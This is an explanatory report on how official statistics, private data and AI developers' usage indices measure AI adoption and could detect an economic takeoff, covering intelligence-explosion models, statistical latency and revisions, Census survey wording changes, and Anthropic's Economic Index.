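# Statistical infrastructure for tracking AI's economic footprint in real time

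## What the data must detect, and how statistical delay works

Artificial intelligence (AI) affects the economy when firms and workers use it and when companies build the data centers it runs on. Over time it may also change which jobs exist, what they pay and how much a country produces. In the United States, most data on these effects come from five sources. The Census Bureau surveys businesses and has asked some of them about AI since 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) measures employment, prices and productivity. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses surveys, tax records and company data to estimate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services a country produces. Payroll firms such as ADP, which pay workers on behalf of other companies, hold records on millions of jobs. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep logs of how customers use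 their models and publish summaries.

Older measures were not designed for a technology that changes work task by task, so people may miss real shifts or recognize them long afterwards. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) gave this as its reason for launching a set of AI indicators in June, including a takeoff tracker inspired by the economist William Nordhaus. How much the delay matters depends on how fast AI changes the economy.

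### Takeoff and intelligence explosion

A *takeoff* is a period in which AI progress, and then economic growth, speeds up far beyond past rates. A fast takeoff takes months or a few years. An *intelligence explosion* is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems. The loop could cause a takeoff, but it could run inside a few companies for some time before economic growth sped up.

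The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), a study of the mathematics, opens by quoting his 1965 argument. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In their account, much depends on a ratio, *r*, which weighs the gains in software from added research labor against the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below.

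Estimates from the history of three subfields of AI research center between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, they imply that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start. The estimates are weak. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval reaches well below 1, and the calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and the months that a training run takes. The 25 AI researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) disagreed about where the loop would lead.

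AI research speeds up first, inside the developers. Better models follow, firms adopt them, and only then do jobs, prices and output change. The first step is the hardest to observe because companies use their research systems internally before anyone else does, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could occur with nothing visible outside. The eventual economic effects could be very large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets out a case for a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, followed by explosive industrial expansion. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model two loops, one in which research sectors speed each other up and one in which higher output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation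 elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, the point where growth in the model becomes infinite.

Forecasts of AI's effect on GDP differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares a historical trend of about 2.07% growth a year with two scenarios. In one, from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth is 30% a year or more. In the other, from a study by the economist Acemoglu, AI adds about 0.12% a year. Even poor statistics would show 30% growth, but the first few months of a takeoff would be hard to detect, because growth would have changed by only a point or so and there would be many other possible explanations.

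### The parts of latency

AI's effects take time to appear in official statistics, partly because the economy itself takes time to change. A firm that buys an AI system in March may not reorganize around it until the following year, and agencies cannot measure the reorganization before it happens. The rest of the delay is *latency*, the time between an economic event and the publication of a statistic that reflects it. The combined delay can be very long. In *A world of abundance?*, the economist Diane Coyle (2025) calls GDP at best a lagging indicator of structural change and notes that steam power and electricity took decades to register in official figures.

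Latency begins with the *reference period*, the days, month, quarter or year that a statistic describes. Statisticians can't total a quarter until it ends, so an event waits up to three months to be counted, depending on how early in the quarter it happens. Collection and processing add more delay, as businesses fill in forms, staff chase late replies, and statisticians adjust the totals for the season and for firms that never answered. The finished figure then waits for a release date that the agency fixed in advance. *A Framework for Data Quality* (2020), from the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM), a group of senior government statisticians, says one reason for fixing these dates is to rule out even the appearance of political interference.

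*Revision* is a later change to a published figure as fuller data arrive. BEA publishes its first estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, a second at about 60 days and a third at about 90. It revises again every fall, and more thoroughly about every five years. *The Reliability of BEA Statistics* (BEA, 2026) explains that the most comprehensive sources, such as tax records, can take months or even years to become available. Between 2000 and 2024, BEA's figure for real GDP growth moved by an average of 0.52 percentage points, up or down, from the first estimate to the third. These revisions have more than halved since 2010–2014. Even so, an AI effect of 0.12 points a year is less than a quarter of the long-run average revision, and detecting it would take many years of data, if it could be detected at all.

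The rest of the latency comes from waiting for further observations. Every series has small, temporary fluctuations, and one odd figure could result from a strike, a storm or an unlucky sample.

A hypothetical case shows how the parts of the delay add up. Suppose that on January 15 a country's customer-service firms switch to a new AI system, and their staff's working hours fall by 4% overnight and stay at that level. One agency publishes average hours for each month three weeks after the month ends. Another publishes a quarterly average 30 days after the quarter ends and revises it twice, at 30-day intervals. Both series often fluctuate temporarily by up to 3%.

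| Publication date | Figure | Days since the change | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 21 | January | 37 | Down 2.2%, since the change covers 17 of 31 days; within the usual range |
| March 21 | February | 65 | Down 4%; outside the usual range, once |
| April 21 | March | 96 | Down 4% again; probably a real change |
| April 30 | First quarter | 105 | Down 3.4%; barely outside the range, and open to revision |
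| June 29 | First quarter, final revision | 165 | Still down 3.4%, if the revisions were small |
| July 30 | Second quarter | 196 | Down 4%; probably a real change |

Someone reading the monthly data has good evidence of the change in April, and someone reading the quarterly data has it in late July. The delay also depends on how the survey is designed. If the monthly agency asked only about one week early in the month, the January figure would not show the change, and the first sign would come on March 21.

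An overnight drop is also easier to detect than a takeoff, which would build up over time. Early figures would capture less of a takeoff, and the effect would keep growing while people waited for more data. An effect that doubled every three months would be more than four times its original size by July 30.

In a simple enough model, the number of observations needed to tell acceleration from steady progress can be calculated exactly. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, treat AI progress as a series of separate improvements that arrive at random moments, either at a constant rate or at a rate that rises by a fixed proportion with each one. If the logarithm of the rate rises by ℓ with each improvement, and ℓ is small, an observer needs roughly 3.2 × ℓ^(−2/3) improvements to hold the chance of mistaking either case for the other to 5%.

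Li and colleagues then apply growth figures from Chan and colleagues. If each improvement raises capability by 1%, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes about 6.6 months and leaves about ten months, on average, before the explosion in the model. If each improvement doubles capability, nine are enough, but they are so infrequent that observing them takes about 17 months and leaves less than two months. These are illustrations, not forecasts. They also assume that the observer knows the starting rate and sees every improvement as it happens, advantages that a reader of economic statistics would not have.

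### Timeliness, accuracy, coverage and attribution

US agencies seem to be converging on the FCSM framework as a common way to describe data quality, according to BEA's director, Vipin Arora (2026). Two of its eleven dimensions matter most here. *Timeliness* is the time between an event and the availability of data about it. *Accuracy* is how close an estimate is to the true value. *Coverage* is the extent to which a source includes the firms, workers or transactions it is supposed to describe. FCSM treats coverage errors as a threat to accuracy, but they deserve separate attention here because AI use is so uneven. *Attribution*, which is not one of the eleven dimensions, is the extent to which a change can be traced to AI rather than to interest rates, a trade dispute or a correction after overhiring.

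A source can do well on one of these and badly on another. GDP covers the whole economy, but it comes out a month or more after the quarter ends and doesn't identify the cause of a rise. A developer can count the use of its own models almost at once and knows that AI is involved, but it can't observe its competitors' customers and can observe little of what its own customers go on to produce. Payroll records are available quickly and in large numbers, but they don't record whether AI was the reason somebody lost a job. *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (American Economic Association [AEA], 2025), which summarizes a meeting of 40 economists and other experts, also notes that private labor-market data of this kind overrepresent larger and more digital businesses.

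Studies inside a single firm are often the best way to attribute changes to AI, since researchers can compare workers before and after a particular AI tool arrives. But these studies cover only firms that choose to share their data, and if firms that cut jobs after adopting AI seldom share it, the studies together will understate displacement.

Timeliness is often in tension with accuracy, as the National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2021) acknowledges, and also with detail. The Census Bureau releases results from its short biweekly business survey about a month after collection ends, while its far more detailed annual survey takes a year or more to prepare. According to the AEA summary, the fuller data are worth the wait for measuring broad economic effects, because changes in productivity and employment should take years to appear. That is reasonable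 if change is slow, but in a takeoff that lasted 17 months, the annual survey would be useful mainly for studying the takeoff afterward.

### Four ways to describe AI use

An *adoption rate* is the share of firms or workers that use AI at all, however little. *Intensity of use* is how much AI they use, measured in hours, tasks, spending or tokens (the word fragments developers use to meter their models). The distinction matters more as adoption spreads. According to the AEA summary, all businesses may soon say they use AI, including both a company that has rebuilt its operations around it and one whose search engine happens to write summaries. An adoption rate already close to 100% could barely rise in a takeoff, but intensity still could.

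In an *employment-weighted rate*, each firm counts in proportion to its number of workers. Take ten firms, nine with 10 workers each and one with 910. If only the large firm uses AI, the adoption rate is 10% and the employment-weighted rate is 91%. Among actual US businesses in 2021, 4.8% reported using AI, compared with 44.2% of those with 25,000 or more employees. The employment-weighted rate is still not the share of workers who use AI, because it counts all of a firm's workers even if only one department uses it.

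*AI exposure* is a score for how far current AI could perform or assist an occupation's tasks, not a measure of actual use. AEA cites a projection that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks for about 80% of US workers, and at least half for 19%. Researchers use such scores to judge whether AI is affecting employment. If employment falls in exposed occupations and holds up elsewhere, AI may be the cause. This evidence is indirect, because exposed occupations may have other things in common.

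### Missed takeoffs and false alarms

Anyone watching these numbers for a takeoff can make two kinds of error. A *missed detection* is a takeoff that triggers no alarm, or triggers one too late to be useful. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when no takeoff is under way. With a given set of data, lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Reducing both requires better data or more of it.

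Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured this trade-off for AI capabilities, which is an easier problem than the economy. They combined many benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, into one capability score and simulated a world in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. Their detector fitted a line with a single bend and raised an alarm if the slope after the bend was a large enough multiple of the slope before it. With moderate noise, it detected the doubling within two to three months. But in simulated worlds with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. Noise mattered more than anything else they varied. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

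Takeoffs are presumably rare, so with a 38% false-alarm rate, most alarms would be wrong. Suppose a takeoff begins in five of every hundred periods and the detector catches 90% of them. It would then raise four or five true alarms and about 36 false ones, so roughly eight in nine alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using their method to flag possible accelerations that need a closer look, not to prove that one has occurred.

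They also ran it on real benchmark results. It found that progress sped up in April 2024 to 1.95 times its earlier rate, just short of their threshold of 2 for a detection. Whether that was a miss depends on what should count as an acceleration, which has no agreed definition. "Intelligence explosion" has none either, and Chan and colleagues leave a precise definition to future work.

If a government misses a takeoff, it may be too late to respond. A false alarm could lead it to halt useful work or pay for emergency measures, and would make the next warning easier to ignore. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) urges caution about treating indicators as trip wires that set off automatic responses, and recommends using them to structure continuing assessment. That advice is sensible when there is time to deliberate, but a committee that met every quarter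 would hold only five or six meetings in the 17 months of the scenario above, and at each one the latest GDP figures would describe a quarter that had already ended.

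## Measuring how many businesses and workers use AI

The most frequently updated official figures on AI use in the United States come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau sends to companies every two weeks. The Bureau started the survey in July 2022 and added questions about AI in September 2023. In the round covering October 19 to November 1, 2026, 25% of businesses reported using AI. Surveys of executives and workers produce much higher numbers, mostly because their questions, respondents and counting methods are different.

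### How the Census Bureau counts AI users

Once a year the U.S. Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees. It takes the same percentage from each industry in each state, and leaves out farms, public administration and a few smaller categories. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), staff split the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and contact one panel every two weeks, returning to the first after 12 weeks. A firm therefore gets four or five requests during its year in the sample, and consecutive results come from different firms.

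Answering the survey is voluntary, and most firms don't respond. In a 2024 filing, officials at the U.S. Census Bureau expected at least 30% to respond. By late 2025 each round drew about 20,000 replies, or 10% of a panel, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. To compensate, statisticians group firms by state, industry and size, and give extra weight to replies from groups that respond less often. But they use only three size classes, and the top one begins at 20 employees. If companies with thousands of workers reply less often than companies with 30, the adjustment can't correct for it. It also can't correct for firms being more likely to reply if they are interested in AI.

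The Bureau withholds any estimate whose standard error is more than half the estimate. This rule affects low rates most. With a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, the Bureau would publish a rate of 40% and withhold a rate of 3%, so in a small industry or state the earliest stage of adoption may never appear in the tables. Companies that operate in several sectors count toward the national total but not toward any sector's total. These companies tend to be large, and large companies use AI most, so the sector rates are probably somewhat too low.

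The results come out much faster than those from any other official source on AI use. The software developer Simon Willison traced one round in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The two-week reference period ended on October 4, 2026, firms replied between October 5 and 18, and the Bureau published the results on October 22. Answers to the regular questions now come out four days after collection closes, rather than a month after. A firm that first used AI during the reference period entered the statistics 18 to 31 days later.

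The survey depends on the government being open. During the shutdown of October and November 2025, the Bureau missed three rounds, which it will not make up, and published a fourth six weeks late.

### A rising series with two breaks

Until the 2025 government shutdown, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Its *BTOS Core Questionnaire V4* lets firms answer yes, no or do not know, and includes a second question about the next six months. According to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, the phrase was meant to exclude simple tasks like drafting emails. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could therefore reasonably have answered no. On November 17, 2025, the Bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions."

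The table's early figures come from Allen and from the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment* (2026). The consultancy Kent Applied compiled the later rounds for *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Reference period | Wording | Businesses answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Producing goods or services | About 5% |
| June 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 9% |
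| Early fall 2025 | Producing goods or services | About 10% |
| November 3–16, 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| January 12–25, 2026 | Any business function | 18.9% |
| April 6–19, 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| June 29–July 12, 2026 | Any business function | 21.5% |
| September 21–October 4, 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| October 5–18, 2026 | Any business function, with "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" | 24.2% |
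| October 19–November 1, 2026 | Same as the previous row | 25.0% |

The jump from about 10% to 17.3% comes mostly from the new wording, which makes any change in the trend much harder to find. In the last year of the old series, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%. In the first 46 weeks of the new one, it rose by 7.3 points, or 42%. Growth therefore sped up in percentage points but slowed in relative terms.

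To choose between the two, an analyst has to guess what rate the old question would have produced in 2026. If the wider wording always catches about 1.7 times as many firms, the 7.3 points correspond to about 4.2 under the old wording, and adoption continued at much the same pace. If the wider wording adds a fixed amount of about seven points, the pace roughly doubled. Allen's industry figures fit neither assumption exactly. At the changeover, the rate rose by 10.6 points (47%) in professional services and 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing. The point increases are closer to each other than the percentage increases are, which is weak evidence for a fixed addition, but differences between industries at one moment are a poor guide to a whole economy over time.

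A survey office can measure the effect of a wording change like this by asking a random half of its panel the old question and the other half the new one. The national series instead stopped under the old wording in early October 2025 and resumed under the new one after the shutdown, so nobody can fully separate the effect of the new question from six weeks of real growth.

In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fitted two connected straight lines to the old series and estimated from the data where they met. The fitted trend steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around late August 2024. Poleg calls the date exploratory, since a search for the best breakpoint will nearly always find one. More data would have settled whether the trend changed then, but the old series ended about 13 months later.

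The rate is also noisy in the short term. It fell from 18.9% in late January 2026 to 17.5% in early February, then returned to 18.9% by early March. A simple random sample of 20,000 firms would have a margin of error of only about half a point either way, but the real margin is presumably wider because the weights are uneven. Analysts usually average several rounds to smooth out these movements. Allen uses four. Willison uses six so that every panel counts once, but a six-round average is centered about five weeks before the latest round.

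In September 2025, a chart from the investment firm Apollo Global Management drew attention for appearing to show AI use falling from a peak of about 14% to 12% among companies with 250 or more employees. A year later, Willison's average for companies of that size was 40.7%, based on the wider question. The dip may have been noise or a real pause that soon ended, but the old series stopped too soon to tell which.

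The second break came after 24 rounds of the new series. An executive order had renamed artificial intelligence, and from October 19, 2026, the Bureau asked whether firms "use Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)." It also replaced the question's examples, which had been technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition, with ones that are mostly uses, such as forecasting, pricing and customer service. So far the yes rate has barely moved. But 13.9% of businesses now answer that they do not know, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), compared with 10–11% in Allen's figures for late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. If it did, it could also lower the yes rate, because firms that switch from "yes" to "do not know" stay in the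 denominator but no longer count as users.

### What firms do with AI

The Bureau has twice added a longer set of questions about AI to get more detail than a yes-or-no answer provides, first in the winter of 2023–24 and again from November 17, 2025, to February 8, 2026. It sent the second supplement to all six panels and pooled about 117,000 replies, and the response rate was again around 10%. It published the results 74 days after collection ended, a longer delay than for the regular questions.

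Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyzed the replies. They found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, or 32% weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the unweighted rate was 50–60%. (For one small sector, which includes forestry and fishing, the employment-weighted rate was too unreliable to publish.)

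Among firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed in the supplement. The most common uses were in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common.

The supplement also covered workers' use of AI in their tasks, separately from the company's use of it in business functions. Workers used AI at 23% of firms, or 41% weighted by employment, a higher rate than for company use. In some firms workers used AI although management had not adopted it, and in others the company had adopted it but workers didn't use it for their tasks. The most common uses of generative AI were writing and editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analyzing documents (47%).

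Among users, 66% said AI only assisted with existing tasks. Of those that had used it to replace tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Employment fell because of AI at 2% of firms. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports that a revised version of the paper keeps these main figures.

Tabarrok compared the two supplements on employment. Firms had to say how AI had affected their total employment over the last six months.

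| Effect on employment | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Tabarrok's title adds "So Far, So Good," which describes the answers fairly, but they are less reassuring as a measure of jobs. A firm that closed a 500-person call center and a firm that let one assistant go each count as one decrease. The 2% of firms could also employ a large share of workers, since companies with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers. The answers were similar across firm sizes, so there is no sign that large employers account for most of the decreases, but the question doesn't measure how many jobs were involved. It also doesn't capture hiring that never happened unless the respondent thinks to count it.

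*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports regressions in which firms that used AI in more functions, and firms that had invested more in reorganizing around it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. Workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no significant link with decreases after controlling for the other two measures. If the relationship is causal, employment effects would grow as firms move from chatbots to redesigned operations, and a count of users would miss that change. But the survey can't establish cause. Firms with more AI also performed better commercially, and a company already planning to shrink may have adopted AI as part of the plan.

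The second supplement came two years after the first, which is too long a gap for tracking a fast change. Bills in Congress would make the supplement permanent. The Bureau also proposed revising the survey to cover AI's economic effects, and it opened another 30 days of public comment in September 2026, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026).

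### Firms' forecasts of their own AI use

In every BTOS round, firms also report whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. If firms know their own plans, their answers could give half a year's warning of a surge in adoption. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a BEA working paper by Highfill and Samuels, tested this by comparing the share of firms that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later.

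At first, firms overestimated how quickly AI use would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, as TechInformed reported from the paper. Adoption then grew faster than firms expected for a period. By the fourth quarter of 2025, their forecasts were close. A little over 20% of firms expected to use AI, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Highfill and Samuels describe this as a learning curve, though they want a longer data series before they rely on it.

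BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' forecasts came within two points of actual use on average, with large differences among industries. But under the old wording, the rate rose by only about two points in a typical six months of 2025, so a forecast of no change might have been nearly as accurate. Firms also underestimated adoption when it accelerated, which makes their forecasts less useful for detecting a takeoff. Even at the end of 2025, when forecasts were generally accurate, professional services and finance, two of the heaviest users, underestimated their growth.

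In the same paper, Highfill and Samuels ran a slower test of whether AI did what its adopters wanted. They compared the reasons early adopters gave for using AI in 2016–2018 with what later happened to output and productivity in their industries. Industries where more adopters wanted to expand their range of goods or services had relatively faster productivity growth. Industries where more wanted to automate labor did not show a statistically significant relative fall in labor's contribution to output growth. Early adopters were a small minority in their industries, so even large effects inside those firms might not show up in industry-wide data.

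### The slower official surveys

Those reasons came from the Annual Business Survey. Jarmin's *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* lists it as one of three Census surveys with AI questions, along with BTOS and a survey of management practices. Economists can link answers from the Annual Business Survey to other records on the same firms, which helps them study which companies adopt AI and what happens to them afterward. They are still basing new research on the 2019 edition in 2026, but the firms it surveyed had adopted AI that predates ChatGPT by years.

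The Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which combines several older Census surveys, is a potential source of data on company spending. According to Newsroom America, its second release came on November 24, 2026, drew on about 350,000 companies and covered 2024. Purchases made in 2024 therefore took between almost 23 months and nearly three years to appear in the data.

In its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked the Census Bureau to add a separate item for AI spending, which would otherwise not appear as AI in the survey. The Bureau instead planned to drop the detailed question on software investment from survey year 2025 onward to reduce the burden on companies. That burden is real, and a survey that few companies complete is of little use, but much of companies' AI spending would fall under software.

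European surveys of AI use also run less often than BTOS. The UK's Office for National Statistics includes AI questions in some rounds of its business conditions survey, a few times a year. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, collects AI use once a year and only from enterprises with at least ten people. That threshold alone makes its rates hard to compare with American ones, since about 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees. The British government also commissions separate research, including the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), which covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how often they use it and what the business spends. The regular BTOS questions omit all three.

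In September 2026, 52.7% of Canadian businesses said they had no plans to use AI, although the share planning to use it had more than doubled since 2024, as Friesen reports in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* (2026).

### Why estimates for 2025 run from 9% to 78%

The results below are from three surveys that American researchers often cite. They cover 2025, except those from the BTOS supplement, which cover the winter of 2025–26.

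| Survey | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS, old wording, June | Firms using AI to produce goods or services | About 9% |
| BTOS, new wording, December | Firms using AI in any function | 18% |
| BTOS supplement | The same, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November | Workers using generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November | Firms using language models, weighted by employment | 54% |
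| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November | Firms using any of seven kinds of AI, weighted by employment | 78% |

The Real-Time Population Survey is a quarterly survey of 5,000 to 6,000 people, who answer for themselves. The Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty goes to executives every month, but when Allen compared the three surveys, it had included the AI questions only once, in a round that drew 1,032 replies.

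Part of the spread is arithmetic. Take an economy with three firms and 1,000 workers:

| Firm | Workers | Reports using AI? | Workers who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | Yes | 400 |
| B | 150 | No | 30, on their own accounts |
| C | 50 | No | 0 |

Three correct measures of AI use can give different rates for the same firms. If three firms employ 1,000 workers in total, and only the one with 800 workers reports using AI, the firm-weighted rate is 33% and the employment-weighted rate is 80%. If 430 of the 1,000 workers use AI, the worker-level rate is 43%.

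The three rates also respond differently to change. If firm C buys AI for a single employee, the firm-weighted rate doubles to 67% and the employment-weighted rate rises to 85%, but the worker-level rate barely moves. If firm A gives AI to its other 400 workers, the worker-level rate rises from 43% to 83% and the other two rates don't change.

The headline BTOS rate counts every firm equally, so very small businesses dominate it. Companies with 250 or more employees employ more than half of American workers but make up only 0.9% of firms. If all of those not yet using AI adopted it tomorrow, the headline rate would rise by about half a percentage point, which is less than it often moves from one survey round to the next. The Bureau's separate figures for large firms are a better way to watch for a takeoff.

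Allen thinks that such differences in samples and units of analysis probably explain most of the gap between the surveys. The BTOS supplement, whose results came out about three weeks after Allen's note, suggests that weighting explains only a small part of it. The gap between BTOS and the executive survey was 60 points, from 18% to 78%. Weighting the BTOS answers by employment raises the BTOS figure to 32%, which leaves a gap of 46 points even though both surveys then weight firms in the same way.

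Differences in the survey questions explain much of the remaining difference. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven technologies that includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. A list helps respondents remember what their firms use, and an executive whose factory has a robot arm can answer yes even if the firm has never used a language model. Counting only language models lowers the executive figure from 78% to 54%. Allen suggests that BTOS respondents may also take "use" to mean more than an occasional query.

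Differences in who answers the surveys probably explain part of the remaining 22-point gap. An executive who has announced an AI strategy may feel some pressure to report that the company uses AI. The person who fills in a Census form may not know what colleagues in other departments do, and about one in ten say they don't. Allen considers this lack of knowledge a meaningful but secondary cause of the gap, and doubts that workers' unreported use is still a major one.

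According to the supplement, firms in which workers use AI for their tasks employ 41% of workers. The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers use generative AI for their jobs. Both figures could be exactly right only if practically every worker in those firms used AI and practically nobody elsewhere did, which isn't believable. The two surveys don't cover quite the same workers, and the question for workers isn't limited to a two-week period, but the most likely explanation is that firms' representatives miss much of their employees' AI use, or that workers overstate it.

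Estimates of AI use at work depend as much on how often someone must use AI to be counted as on who answers the survey. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 40.7% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025, 35.2% had used it in the last week, and 12% had used it every day that week. The polling firm Gallup put daily use at 8% in mid-2025.

Spending records don't depend on what survey respondents know or remember. Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, publishes an index of the share of its business customers that pay for AI products. The share was more than half in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The BTOS rate at the time was about 24%. Ramp's records show actual payments, which are stronger evidence than survey answers. But firms that choose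 a young financial technology company for their payments are not typical of American businesses, so the level of the index is a poor guide to the whole economy. The index also misses free tools and AI features inside software that a firm already pays for, and it would count a company with a single unused subscription. Its direction is more useful than its level, provided that Ramp's mix of customers stays fairly stable.

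### Saturation and intensity

Some adoption rates are already approaching their ceiling. The rate in the executive survey is 78%, so it can rise by at most 22 percentage points. The BTOS rate has more room to rise, but much of the increase will have to come from the smallest firms because there are so many of them, and these firms account for little of the country's output.

Intensity of use has far more room to grow, since most use still seems to be light. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week with it. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and cut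 employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

Use is starting from such a low level that it could multiply with little effect on the adoption rate. Suppose 80% of firms use AI for an average of 1.5 hours per worker each week, and a year later 90% use it for 15 hours. Total hours of use would grow more than elevenfold, while the adoption rate would rise by only an eighth. A survey that recorded hours would measure this growth. The BTOS supplement's counts of functions and tasks would also reflect some of it, if the Bureau ran the supplement often enough.

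Hours of use are also limited as a measure, because they count the time a person spends with AI, not the work that AI does. An employee who spends an hour each evening instructing AI agents that then work until morning would report one hour of use whether there were two agents or two hundred. Spending or token counts would show the difference, and the companies that run the models have the most direct records of tokens.

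## Usage data published by AI developers

Some AI developers publish a *usage index*, a regular summary of what customers use their models for. The main example is the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025 and covers Claude, Anthropic's family of models. It describes the mix of uses in detail but includes very little information on total use, which could grow many times over without changing the mix.

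### How Anthropic makes its index

For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic drew two random samples from the week of November 13–20, 2025 (*Economic primitives*, Anthropic 2026). One contained a million conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans of Claude.ai, which are mostly consumer accounts. The other contained a million records from its application programming interface (API), which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Each API record is a single prompt and response with no link to earlier requests, so it may come from the middle of a long job. The API sample also excludes requests that companies send to Claude through another firm's cloud service.

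Anthropic then has Claude classify the records by answering a fixed set of questions about each anonymized transcript, and the researchers work only with the totals. One question matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. If someone asks Claude to fix a broken program, the conversation counts toward "modifying software to correct errors." That was the most common task in November 2025, accounting for 6% of Claude.ai conversations and a tenth of API records. Anthropic can infer an occupation and a typical wage from the task, but it doesn't know the user's job, so a shop owner who fixes a website adds to programmers' share of usage.

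Finally, Anthropic adds up the answers and releases them as public data files. Anthropic's *Data Documentation* sets a minimum of 200 conversations for a country and 100 for a region within a country. API data have no geographic breakdown. The files include conversation counts, but these come from a sample of fixed size, so they can't show growth. Anthropic also reports the tokens and cost of API tasks only relative to the average, which it sets to 1.0 in each release. If every task began to need three times as many tokens, the published figures would stay the same.

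### Automation, augmentation and the primitives

Since the first edition, Anthropic has sorted conversations by how the user and Claude work together. *Automation* covers two patterns. In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a feedback loop, the user also hands over a task but returns with corrections. *Augmentation* covers conversations in which users learn about a subject, develop a piece of work with Claude, or ask it to check their own work. A few conversations fit none of these patterns.

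The January 2026 edition added five *economic primitives*, simple measures that Claude estimates for each conversation. The figures below are for November 2025.

| Primitive | What Claude estimates | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Time a person would need without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| | Time the person needs with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Skill | Years of education needed to understand the prompt and the response; whether the user could have done the task alone | About 12 years for the prompt | Users more often able to do the task alone |
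| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use | 46% work, 19% coursework, 35% personal | 74% work |
| Autonomy | How far Claude makes its own decisions, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 | Somewhat lower |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% | 49% |

Autonomy and automation are easy to confuse. A request to translate a paragraph into French is highly automated, because the user does none of the work, but it gives Claude few decisions to make.

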